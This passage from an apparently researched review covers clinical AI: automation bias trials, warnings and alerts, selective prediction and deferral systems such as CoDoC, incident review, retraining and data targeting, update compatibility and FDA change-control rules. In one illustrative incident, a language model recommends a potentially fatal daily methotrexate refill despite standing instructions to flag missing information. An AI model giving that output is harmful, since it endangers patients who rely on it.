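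Wrong advice can also change where a doctor looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI wrongly cleared some cancers. Radiologists' median sensitivity on these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they looked at them less often and for less time. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 with cancers that the AI missed. If the percentages refer to those 14, the typical radiologist found ten of the cancers without AI and five or six with it.

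### General training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues later published in *NEJM AI*, studied 44 physicians practising in Pakistan who had general AI training. All had completed 20 hours on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

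Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed recommendations on half of their cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice did no harm on the other half of the cases, it lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

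The trial shows that 20 hours of general training does not make physicians catch such errors reliably. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial with the same limitation, since all 60 of its physicians had AI training.

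General training probably has only a modest benefit, because it teaches doctors that a fluent answer may be wrong but doesn't tell them which answers to doubt. A doctor who takes the lesson seriously has to check every answer, and few have time for that.

### Warnings that a tool can err

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians trained in trauma care made decisions about simulated emergencies, some of them with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers gave participants a general warning that the system could occasionally make mistakes, but didn't tell them how often. Everyone heard the same warning, so the study can't measure whether it helped.

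A second trial from Pakistan comes closest to testing a warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models and was shown with a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

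The trial gave physicians both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The rating probably helped more, because a single benchmark figure gives no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. But the rating applies only to an individual answer and doesn't teach physicians which kinds of cases ChatGPT gets wrong.

The alarm may also work less well on errors a model makes by itself. Other language models can easily disagree with an error a researcher planted, but Zöller and colleagues' comparison suggests that they are more likely to share one of ChatGPT's own. The alarm could then give the shared error a green light, making the physician more confident in it.

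A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that told some clinicians about a tool's specific weakness and compared their decisions with those of colleagues who weren't told. It also found no trial that tested the effect of telling clinicians only a tool's error rate. The closest was a study with mock jurors, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When a radiologist and an AI had both missed a brain bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient suing the radiologist, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

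| Preparation or aid | Study | Did it have a comparison group without it? |
|---|---|---|
| General AI training | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | No |
| General warning that the tool can err | *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* | No |
| Benchmark accuracy plus a rating of each answer | Qazi and colleagues | Yes |
| Heat maps | Jabbour and colleagues | Yes |
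| Knowledge of a specific failure pattern | None found | – |

One reason for the gap is that researchers who want to measure over-reliance usually have to hide the errors. The trauma researchers left out the accuracy figure to avoid biasing participants. AuntMinnieEurope describes a study in which researchers changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. A specific warning would have spoiled that experiment by keeping the errors from having their usual effect, which is the purpose of such a warning in a hospital.

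The evidence that specific warnings help clinicians is indirect. Pathologists who remembered the advice about grade groups 1 and 2 gained more from the biopsy tool than those who didn't, and lessons about an AI's weak spots sometimes helped online workers. Researchers could easily adapt Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 experiment to test such warnings directly. They could tell a random half of the clinicians that the model overcalls pneumonia in patients over 80, then compare both groups' accuracy on patients above and below that age.

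### Between knowing and acting

A doctor who knows about an AI tool's weakness may still follow its wrong answer. The simplest reason is that the doctor doesn't notice that the case fits the warning. The mammography study suggests that this is more likely when the AI gives a wrong all-clear, since radiologists looked less at cancers the AI had cleared. A warning about small cancers is then of little use, as with small collapsed lungs, because the doctor has to find the cancer before knowing that the warning applies.

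The timing of the advice matters too. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may show its answer first. The doctor may then look mainly for signs that support that answer. Gaube and colleagues suggest that giving advice only on request might help, but the physicians in Qazi's first trial could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

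Forgetting is hard to study in a single session. Gaube and colleagues' experiment took 10 to 15 minutes, and the physicians in Qazi's study had only 75 minutes. In the eight-week biopsy study, nearly half of the pathologists who responded did not mention the grading advice afterwards.

Time pressure and tiredness probably make over-reliance worse. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration of Qazi's first trial, lists both as likely causes, but the trial didn't vary either. Its physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many doctors get with a patient, so wrong advice can do damage even without severe time pressure.

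A warning is also less useful if doctors lose the skill they need to decide cases without the AI. If years of relying on the AI lowered the doctor's accuracy on unusual cases in the thousand-case clinic from 85% to 70%, deciding those cases without it would add only 16 correct decisions instead of 31. None of the trials above could have detected such a decline, because each tested doctors over a short period.

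Some doctors suspect an error but have no better diagnosis to offer, which is another reason for a warning to name the next test to order. In Gaube and colleagues' study, doctors were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong, so at least some of them had doubts about the advice they followed. The study also counted any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the doctor proposed instead.

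Doctors may also fear being blamed for overriding a tool that turns out to be right. In the mock-juror study, the radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found a problem that the radiologist missed. A hospital that tells its doctors to distrust a tool in certain cases should therefore put the instruction in writing, with the evidence behind it.

### Reminders and their cost

Software can help clinicians remember a warning by showing it when it applies, but they don't necessarily act on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which showed clinicians in Kenya a red alert when it detected a likely mistake. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group without the tool. The figure fell to 20% after Penda, the clinics' operator, made the tool more reliable and started actively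 introducing it to staff, while the comparison group stayed at 40%.

Those alerts were about clinicians' errors, not the AI's, but reminders about an AI's weakness would face the same problem. A hospital should check whether clinicians act on such reminders before relying on them.

Reminders also take up clinicians' attention, and how much depends on how precisely the software targets them. Suppose the thousand-case clinic has a detector that recognises 80 of the 100 unusual cases and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 ordinary ones. It shows 125 reminders, and the AI is wrong in about 40 of those cases. If the software showed a reminder on every case, the AI would be wrong in only one in ten of them. At ten seconds each, the targeted reminders would take about 21 minutes per 1,000 cases. Reminders on every case would take nearly three hours and would also cause alert fatigue.

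The trials probably overstate how useful reminders would be in practice, because so much of the advice in them was wrong. Half of the recommendations in the trial of ChatGPT's traffic lights contained errors. With a more accurate tool, a larger share of the red lights would be false alarms, and each false alarm would give physicians another reason to ignore later red lights.

Changing the form of the AI's output may protect clinicians without asking them to remember anything. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to somebody in a mental health crisis. Participants who received recommendations from a biased AI chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI flagged features of the case without recommending an action, participants'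 decisions remained unbiased. This approach suits tools whose findings are useful by themselves, but is harder to apply to tools that only output a diagnosis.

### Withholding the answer

The main alternative to teaching clinicians about a weakness is to build software that doesn't answer in cases it handles poorly, which researchers call selective prediction. Clinicians then have much less to remember, and this may well be the better choice when software can reliably detect such cases, for example when a patient is outside the approved age range.

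Developers have mostly tested selective prediction in simulations, which assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, clinicians decide just as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians treating patients with breathing failure. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, so the software could withhold one and show the others. Clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a withheld prediction. Here, "defer" means that the software leaves the decision to a person, the reverse of its usual meaning in this reference.

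The table covers the conditions that the AI predicted incorrectly, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the software less perfect.

| | Clinicians without AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

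Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from causing unnecessary treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed about 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions for which the AI did show a prediction. For these patients, missing a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

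Clinicians in this group had been told what the message meant. Before continuing, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. This is a small example of people knowing a fact about a tool and not acting on it, though ticking a box is weak evidence of understanding.

Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only two points among those who had. Experience may have taught the second group how to interpret the AI's silence. But that group was also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

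The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed treatments. On the other hand, the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the software hid every wrong one, whereas real software would show some of them.

### Passing the case to a person

CoDoC, a system from Google, assigns each case to either an AI or a clinician to read. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and the final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic tool and needs only the tool's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct answer for each past case.

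From these, CoDoC estimates how accurate the tool and the clinicians are at each confidence score. In its simplest form, the comparison is

advantage(z) = P(clinician right | z) − P(AI right | z)

where z is the confidence score and P(… | z) is the probability of being right among cases with that score. If the advantage is positive, the case goes to a clinician. Suppose that at a score of 0.5, clinicians are right 80% of the time and the AI 60%. CoDoC would hand over those cases. At a score of 0.02, the AI might be right 99% of the time and clinicians 97%, so CoDoC would use the AI's answer and no clinician would read the case. The full version lets a hospital choose how much to weigh missed disease against false alarms. It also smooths the estimates, because a hospital may have only a few dozen past cases with the disease.

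On historic British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two people without missing more cancers, and it cut the number of readings by two thirds. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, stress that this work was theoretical and that nobody had tried the system in real care. The calculation used opinions that clinicians had already recorded, so it assumed that they would judge cases the same way when CoDoC handed them over. Jabbour and colleagues later tested this assumption, but their result may not fully apply to CoDoC, which hands over the whole case instead of withholding some predictions while showing others.

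CoDoC also helps only if clinicians outperform the AI on cases with at least some confidence scores. Dvijotham and colleagues tried it with five commercial tools that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of the tools but did not help the two most accurate. Even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, it gained almost nothing for those two, so no rule based only on their confidence scores could have helped much.

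Later studies disagree on whether clinicians do better where the AI is unsure.

- In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, physicians reading chest X-rays for a severe lung condition were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. Letting the AI read first and hand over uncertain cases beat both the AI and the physicians alone.
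- A Dutch team's similar method for mammograms reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing how many cancers they found, according to Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. But radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms that the AI was unsure about.
- *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at diagnosing early liver scarring. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

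Clinicians may still get a difficult case wrong when the software hands it to them. A hospital therefore has to compare its own clinicians with the tool on the cases the software would hand over, and repeat the comparison if the clinicians start to see far fewer ordinary cases.

### What these systems miss

A confidence score can reveal a weak subgroup that nobody has described. CoDoC wasn't given the women's ages, but it passed more mammograms to clinicians when the women were over 70, a group for whom the AI raised more false alarms than radiologists did. It did so because the AI's scores for those women tended to fall in the range where clinicians were more accurate.

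Using the AI's score to decide which X-rays a clinician should read doesn't work when the AI is confidently wrong. Suppose 1,000 X-rays get a very low score, meaning the AI is almost sure there is no disease. Unknown to anyone, 20 of them belong to a subgroup that the AI reads poorly. It is wrong on ten of those and on five of the other 980. Clinicians would be wrong on 30 of the 1,000, but on only three of the 20. Because the AI makes 15 errors in total and clinicians would make 30, a rule based on the score leaves all 1,000 to the AI. If the developers knew about the subgroup and could detect it, they could send those 20 X-rays to a clinician and reduce the errors from 15 to eight.

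The models that missed every collapsed lung in Kale and Bajwa's audit are an extreme case. At least one was so confident that a score-based rule would have had little basis for withholding its answers. Software that acts alone on confident answers also removes the doctor who might have noticed an error. Withholding answers doesn't replace the search for failure patterns, because developers can't write a rule for a confident error until they know about it.

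The software also can't use information it isn't given. The Singapore X-ray tool, for example, could rate a shadow as abnormal with high confidence when the doctor knew from an earlier X-ray that it was shrinking. The confidence score wouldn't reflect that earlier X-ray. If the tool decides alone, the decision leaves out what the doctor knows about the patient.

Researchers are trying to solve this by letting language models ask questions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a model answer, request more information about the patient, or pass the case to a clinician. It cites earlier work showing that a model with high diagnostic accuracy may still be poor at deciding when not to answer. Asking works only if the model detects that information is missing. A doctor who already knows that a tool ignores earlier X-rays can compare them with the current one without waiting for the tool to ask.

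## From a known weakness to new data and an updated model

A hospital that discovers a failure in an AI tool can warn its clinicians the same day. Correcting the failure takes longer, because somebody has to work out why it happened, choose a fix and check that it hasn't caused new errors. If the tool changes, clinicians have to unlearn part of what they knew about it.

### Reviewing a single failure

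Hospitals already monitor models and collect incident reports, but neither explains individual AI errors well. Monitoring can show that a model's accuracy has dropped without showing why it failed on a particular patient. An ordinary incident report describes the harm but often leaves out what the clinician typed or which version of the software was running. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing the morbidity and mortality conference from surgery, where doctors review cases that went badly and decide what to change, without blaming anyone.

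In this framework, the clinician who noticed the error or near miss fills in 12 fields. These cover the setting, the tool, the clinician's role, the input, the output and the harm that could have followed. The clinician also states what a safe output would have been and cites evidence for it, which gives the developer something to test.

Investigators add information that the clinician usually can't find out. They look for the tool's exact version and settings, check whether it received complete data, and compare its approved use with how the clinician used it. They also ask whether the hospital's monitoring should have caught the problem. If nobody kept the logs, investigators continue the review and treat the missing logs as a weakness to fix.

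The reviewers then describe the event as a chain with four links: trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action. One example in the paper involves methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking it daily can be fatal. A doctor sees a new patient whose old records list a dose of 10 mg but not how often she takes it. Her pill bottle is labeled for daily use, and she asks for a refill. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling 10 mg daily with routine monitoring.

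| Link | Meaning | Methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a bottle that said "daily" |
| Mechanism | How the tool produced the risk | It accepted the bottle's instruction and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | The effect on care | An unsafe recommendation that could poison the patient if the doctor followed it |
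| Corrective action | What the hospital or developer will change | An automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug, a step to verify transferred records, pharmacist review of high-risk refills, and monitoring of similar refills |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism helps reviewers avoid an incomplete fix. Better record transfer would have prevented this error, but the model might still accept the next wrong label. The model's standing instructions already required it to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on, so adding a similar general instruction is unlikely to be enough.

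The evidence for the framework is thin. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative cases, which they generated by prompting two language models rather than collecting incidents from hospitals. Two clinicians classified each case on the four links and agreed on all 20 classifications. The clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The framework also has no fixed list of categories, so it isn't clear how different two answers had to be to count as a disagreement. No hospital has yet tested whether these reviews prevent failures from recurring.

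One reviewed case also doesn't establish a limitation, because it doesn't show how often the model fails. The developer can find out by changing one detail at a time, such as completing the records, correcting the bottle's label or choosing another drug, and running each version many times. If the model accepts wrong instructions for many drugs, a warning about methotrexate alone would be too narrow. Counting reports can't replace these tests, because clinicians report only the errors they notice and link to the AI.

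### Choosing the remedy

Retraining is only one possible response to a failure, and often not the quickest.

| Remedy | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The model has seen few such cases and improves as it sees more | Slow, and may cause errors elsewhere |
| Better labels | The reference standard is often wrong for these cases | Takes specialists' time |
| Retuning | The model misses too much disease or raises too many false alarms | Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other |
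| Fixed software check | Somebody can state the rule exactly and the software has the necessary data | Covers only that rule |
| Changed workflow | The error does harm because of how people use the output | Takes staff time on every case |
| Restricted use | Clinicians or software can recognise the cases and have a better alternative | Gives up the tool's help there |

A fixed check suits the methotrexate error because the safe frequency is known and the prescription includes the proposed one. It would still work after the hospital changed models. It should prompt for a reason instead of blocking every daily prescription, since some cancer treatments use other schedules.

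Wrong labels are easy to mistake for a shortage of data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes subgroup label bias, in which the labels are systematically wrong for one subgroup. The researchers simulated it by relabelling some patients' dense breasts as not dense in mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. More mammograms with the same mistake would teach the model to repeat it. Testing against the wrong labels would also hide the problem, because the model would score well for reproducing the error. Specialists therefore need to recheck a sample of the labels before anyone pays for more data.

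A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A well-known American algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Black patients had received less care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used this example to test AEquity in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. AEquity estimates from a small sample how many examples a model needs to learn each group's data. If the estimates for two groups with the same label differ a lot, the label may not mean the same thing for both.

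With total cost as the label, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by nearly 40%. When the researchers used the number of active chronic conditions instead, they found no significant difference. This suggested changing the label, since more cost data could not have fixed the problem.

A hospital can change its workflow or restrict a tool immediately, but usually only the developer can retrain it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* presents warnings as a way to work with an imperfect model while its developers improve it. The biopsy team described earlier combined several remedies by relabelling slides, collecting difficult cases and retuning the model.

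### Deciding which data to collect

If more data is the answer, the developer has to decide which cases to pay for. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, developed an early method for this. It starts by training a model on samples of different sizes and measuring the error on each subgroup. It then fits a learning curve, which predicts how the error will fall as the number of training examples grows:

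error = b · n^(−a)

Here n is the number of training examples from the subgroup, b sets the height of the curve, and a sets how steeply it falls. Slice Tuner uses the curves to choose how many new examples, dᵢ, to collect for each subgroup i. It makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ eᵢ + λ · Σᵢ max(0, eᵢ/A − 1), where eᵢ = bᵢ(nᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ)

The first part adds up the predicted errors. The second adds a penalty, scaled by λ, for each subgroup whose error is above the average, A. The total cost of the new examples must equal the budget.

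In an invented example, a model has trained on 100 crushed slides and 100 faintly stained ones. It is wrong on 30% of crushed slides and 40% of faint ones. The curve is steep for crushed slides (a = 0.5) and nearly flat for faint ones (a = 0.1). The developer can afford to label 300 more slides, and both kinds cost the same to label. The table shows the expected errors on 100 new slides of each kind, ignoring the penalty.

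| New slides labelled | Errors on faint slides | Errors on crushed slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| 300 faint | 34.8 | 30.0 | 64.8 |
| 150 of each | 36.5 | 19.0 | 55.5 |
| 50 faint, 250 crushed | 38.4 | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| 300 crushed | 40.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 |

Adding slides only from the subgroup with the highest error is the worst of these plans, because more faint slides improve the model so little. The best split is close to 50 and 250. But if faint slides were five times as common in the clinic, an even split would be better, leaving about 201 errors in 600 slides instead of 208. Slice Tuner's formula counts every subgroup equally, so a hospital would need to weight each one by how common it is and how much harm its errors do.

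Tae and Whang tested Slice Tuner on photographs of clothing and faces, handwritten digits, and census records. In one test with clothing, they added 3,000 photographs to the training data. The loss, a measure of error that also takes the model's confidence into account, fell from 0.472 to 0.355 when they spread the new photographs evenly, and to 0.341 when they used Slice Tuner to divide them. Nearly nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from having more data. Targeting made more difference to the weak subgroups, reducing the average gap between a subgroup's loss and the overall loss by 0.110, compared with 0.053 for the even split.

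New data for one subgroup can also affect others. When the researchers added only photographs of white men to a face dataset, the model got better on white women but worse on most other groups. Slice Tuner therefore collects data in batches and updates its curves along the way.

The method is hard to apply to rare clinical subgroups, because fitting the curves also takes data. Tae and Whang set aside 500 examples of each subgroup to measure the loss. A hospital looking for 250 crushed slides to train on may not have another 500 to test on.

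### Medical results before and after

Gulamali and colleagues also tested targeted data on chest X-rays. They simulated data collection by drawing X-rays from a large public dataset, up to a total of 30,000. For each finding, AEquity recommended either a balanced sample or extra X-rays from one racial group. The table gives the model's AUC before and after adding the data for five of the nine findings.

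| Finding | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 to 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69 to 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 to 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.64 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 0.67 to 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.61 |

Gulamali and colleagues report that the performance gap between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the finding. The atelectasis result was a real success because the model got much better on Black patients and no worse on white patients. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse on white patients, and for consolidation it got worse on both groups. A developer who reports only the gap could present the pneumonia and consolidation results as successes too.

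Targeting also helped less with a stronger type of model. When AEquity changed the mix of training data for five findings, the AUC for Black patients rose by at most 0.013 for three of them and fell slightly for the other two. Without targeting, the stronger model's AUC for pneumothorax in Black patients was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the weaker model with targeting. A developer may therefore improve results for a poorly served subgroup more by switching to a better model than by collecting data for the old one.

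The study compared racial groups, so it can't show how well targeting would work for a clinical pattern such as crushed tissue. Similar comparisons for commercial products are rarely possible, because few studies report results by subgroup. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) gave results by sex, age or race, and the share had not risen in recent years.

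### Labels from doctors at work

Clinicians who correct a tool during their ordinary work could supply labels with little extra work. To try this, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) built Impetus, a prototype that looks for tumours in lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, and described it in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*. The software draws two boxes around areas that look unlike the rest of the slide, and the pathologist marks each as tumour or normal. Pathologists can also draw their own boxes, without tracing the exact edge of a tumour. Impetus immediately retrains part of its model on these labels.

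Eight pathologists each used Impetus on 12 slides. They understood the idea, and one was willing to do the extra work to improve the model. But almost all their labels were on boxes the software had suggested, and only one looked for other areas to label. When the predictions were wrong, the pathologists usually made the diagnosis themselves and left the model uncorrected. Gu and colleagues think the main reason was that the screen didn't show the pathologists whether their labels were helping. They provided too few labels for the researchers to measure whether the model improved.

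Labels collected this way can correct false alarms, because the software has already marked those areas. They are much less likely to correct missed tumours, which pathologists worry about more. Impetus also struggled to detect small tumours, which pathologists most wanted help with. A hospital using such a system would need to ask doctors to label some areas the software had not marked.

Retraining during use also makes the model hard to test. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate it after every few labels. Any list of its weaknesses could be out of date within hours. It would be safer to save the labels, retrain the model separately, and release it as a numbered version after testing.

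### Why a known failure may stay unfixed

Some failures are too rare to fix with data, because the developer would have to search thousands of slides to find enough examples. How quickly the error falls as training slides are added matters even more. In the invented example, halving the error on crushed slides takes four times as many training slides, while halving it on faint slides would take about 1,000 times as many. A specialist must also label each example, which may cost more than finding the slide.

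Fixing one weakness can also create others, so some developers are reluctant to try. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other organisations with limited resources. One pet-care company, whose data was mostly videos of dogs, retrained its model whenever it collected more data, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The company couldn't afford to train the model several times on the same data and keep the best version, as a richer company could. It therefore put off adding more varied data until its users' needs made this unavoidable.

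Other developers expect users to catch the errors. An executive at a healthcare diagnostics start-up considered its model's blind spots "low risk", since a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth call this reliance on human judgement troubling, because people tend to follow a model even when they could do better alone. Warning clinicians about a weakness may reduce the pressure to fix it, if the developer treats the warning as a permanent solution. A hospital can guard against this by recording who is responsible for the fix and when it is due, as the morbidity and mortality framework requires.

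### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

Even a successful fix can lead people who knew the old model well to make worse decisions. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor using an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

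They measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new model fails on every case the old one got right.

Suppose the thousand-case clinic updates its AI. The old version was weak on the 100 unusual cases. The new one largely fixes that but is worse on elderly patients, who make up 100 of the 900 ordinary cases.

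| Cases | Old AI right | New AI right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unusual | 54 | 90 | 54 |
| 100 elderly | 94 | 70 | 68 |
| 800 others | 752 | 760 | 745 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 867 |

The AI's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, and the compatibility score is 867/900, or 0.96. But clinicians who know only the old limitation still decide the unusual cases alone and follow the AI on everything else. They now make 915 correct decisions (85 + 70 + 760), down from 931. If somebody tells them to follow the AI on unusual cases and decide alone on elderly patients, they make 935 correct decisions.

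A high compatibility score can therefore hide a harmful change, just as high overall accuracy can. In the clinic, 26 of the 33 new errors are on elderly patients, and the score for that subgroup is only 0.72. In the doctor's example above, the overall score would be at least 0.979 even if the new version made all its errors on patients the old one got right. Developers should calculate the score separately for each subgroup on which users have learned to trust the tool. Bansal and colleagues similarly define a "locally compatible" update as one that stays right wherever the user trusted the old model and it was right. New errors do much less harm on cases that clinicians already decide without the tool.

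The researchers tested the effect of updates in their assembly-line game. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. If the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had failed on, players did better than with no update. If it failed on new kinds of objects, they did worse than with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

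Ordinary retraining can cause large changes of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained another on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. The compatibility score was 0.76 when they used a small neural network. Few products start from 200 examples, so most real updates are probably less disruptive.

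Developers can make an update more compatible by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases that the old model got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (loss on cases the old model got right)

A larger λ preserves more of the old model's strengths. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the idea by adjusting the penalty to each user. This is less practical in a hospital, which would have to test a separate model for each doctor.

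### Rules on changing a medical device

In the United States, a developer who changes an approved medical device may have to apply to the FDA again. The developer can avoid this for planned changes to AI by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) notes that the 2024 version extended the guidance from machine learning to AI-enabled software more generally.

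According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make the changes it covers without a new application.

For the X-ray tool that misses collapsed lungs in rotated patients, a plan might propose retraining on more X-rays of these patients. It could require the new version to miss fewer collapsed lungs in rotated patients without missing more in other patients or raising many more false alarms. It could also set a minimum compatibility score for each important subgroup. But a plan can't include a specific fix for a weakness that nobody has found yet. Some changes will still need a new application, and the guidance explains when, according to *FDA Issues Guidance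 on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Developers also need to watch for new weaknesses after an update. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends deciding in advance which subgroups to monitor and making sure somebody can act on the results. The subgroups it suggests include those defined by scanner manufacturer and image quality, as well as by age and sex.

The FDA's guidance also covers labelling, which is one way for users to learn about a change. In the thousand-case clinic, a notice with only a version number and a claim of improved accuracy could do harm, because it would encourage clinicians to trust the AI more on elderly patients. A useful notice would identify the old warning to drop and the new one to adopt.

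### Whether lessons date too quickly to teach

Some educators doubt that lessons about a particular tool are worth teaching when the tool changes often. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) raises this concern about prompt-writing tips, which may become obsolete when the model changes. In the study, 36 students used a language model to analyse data. A short demonstration improved the students' prompts, but the researchers think skills such as evaluating the model's output probably need guided practice. Such skills should remain useful across many models, but general training did not stop planted errors from lowering physicians' scores in the first Pakistani trial.

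The concern is reasonable, because an outdated lesson can be worse than none. After the update in the thousand-case clinic, clinicians who always follow the AI make 920 correct decisions, five more than those who apply the old lesson. But before the update, the lesson added 31 correct decisions per 1,000 cases. It would do more harm than good only if clinicians kept using it for about six times as long after the update as before it. A clinic that corrected the lesson promptly would keep nearly all the benefit. The balance would be worse if the old lesson told clinicians to trust the AI on cases where it had since become dangerous.

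Lessons also go out of date at different speeds. A warning that an X-ray tool doesn't compare images with earlier ones stays true until the developer redesigns the tool to do so. A weakness that comes from the training data may disappear when the developer next retrains the model. Practice cases take time to prepare, so hospitals could use them for longer-lasting lessons and put lessons that are likely to change in a sentence on the screen.

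Hopkins and Booth argue that onboarding should continue after users start work and that developers should revisit it at every update. Rather than repeat the whole course, a developer can run the new version on the old practice cases before release, find the ones where clinicians should now make a different choice, and show clinicians those cases again.
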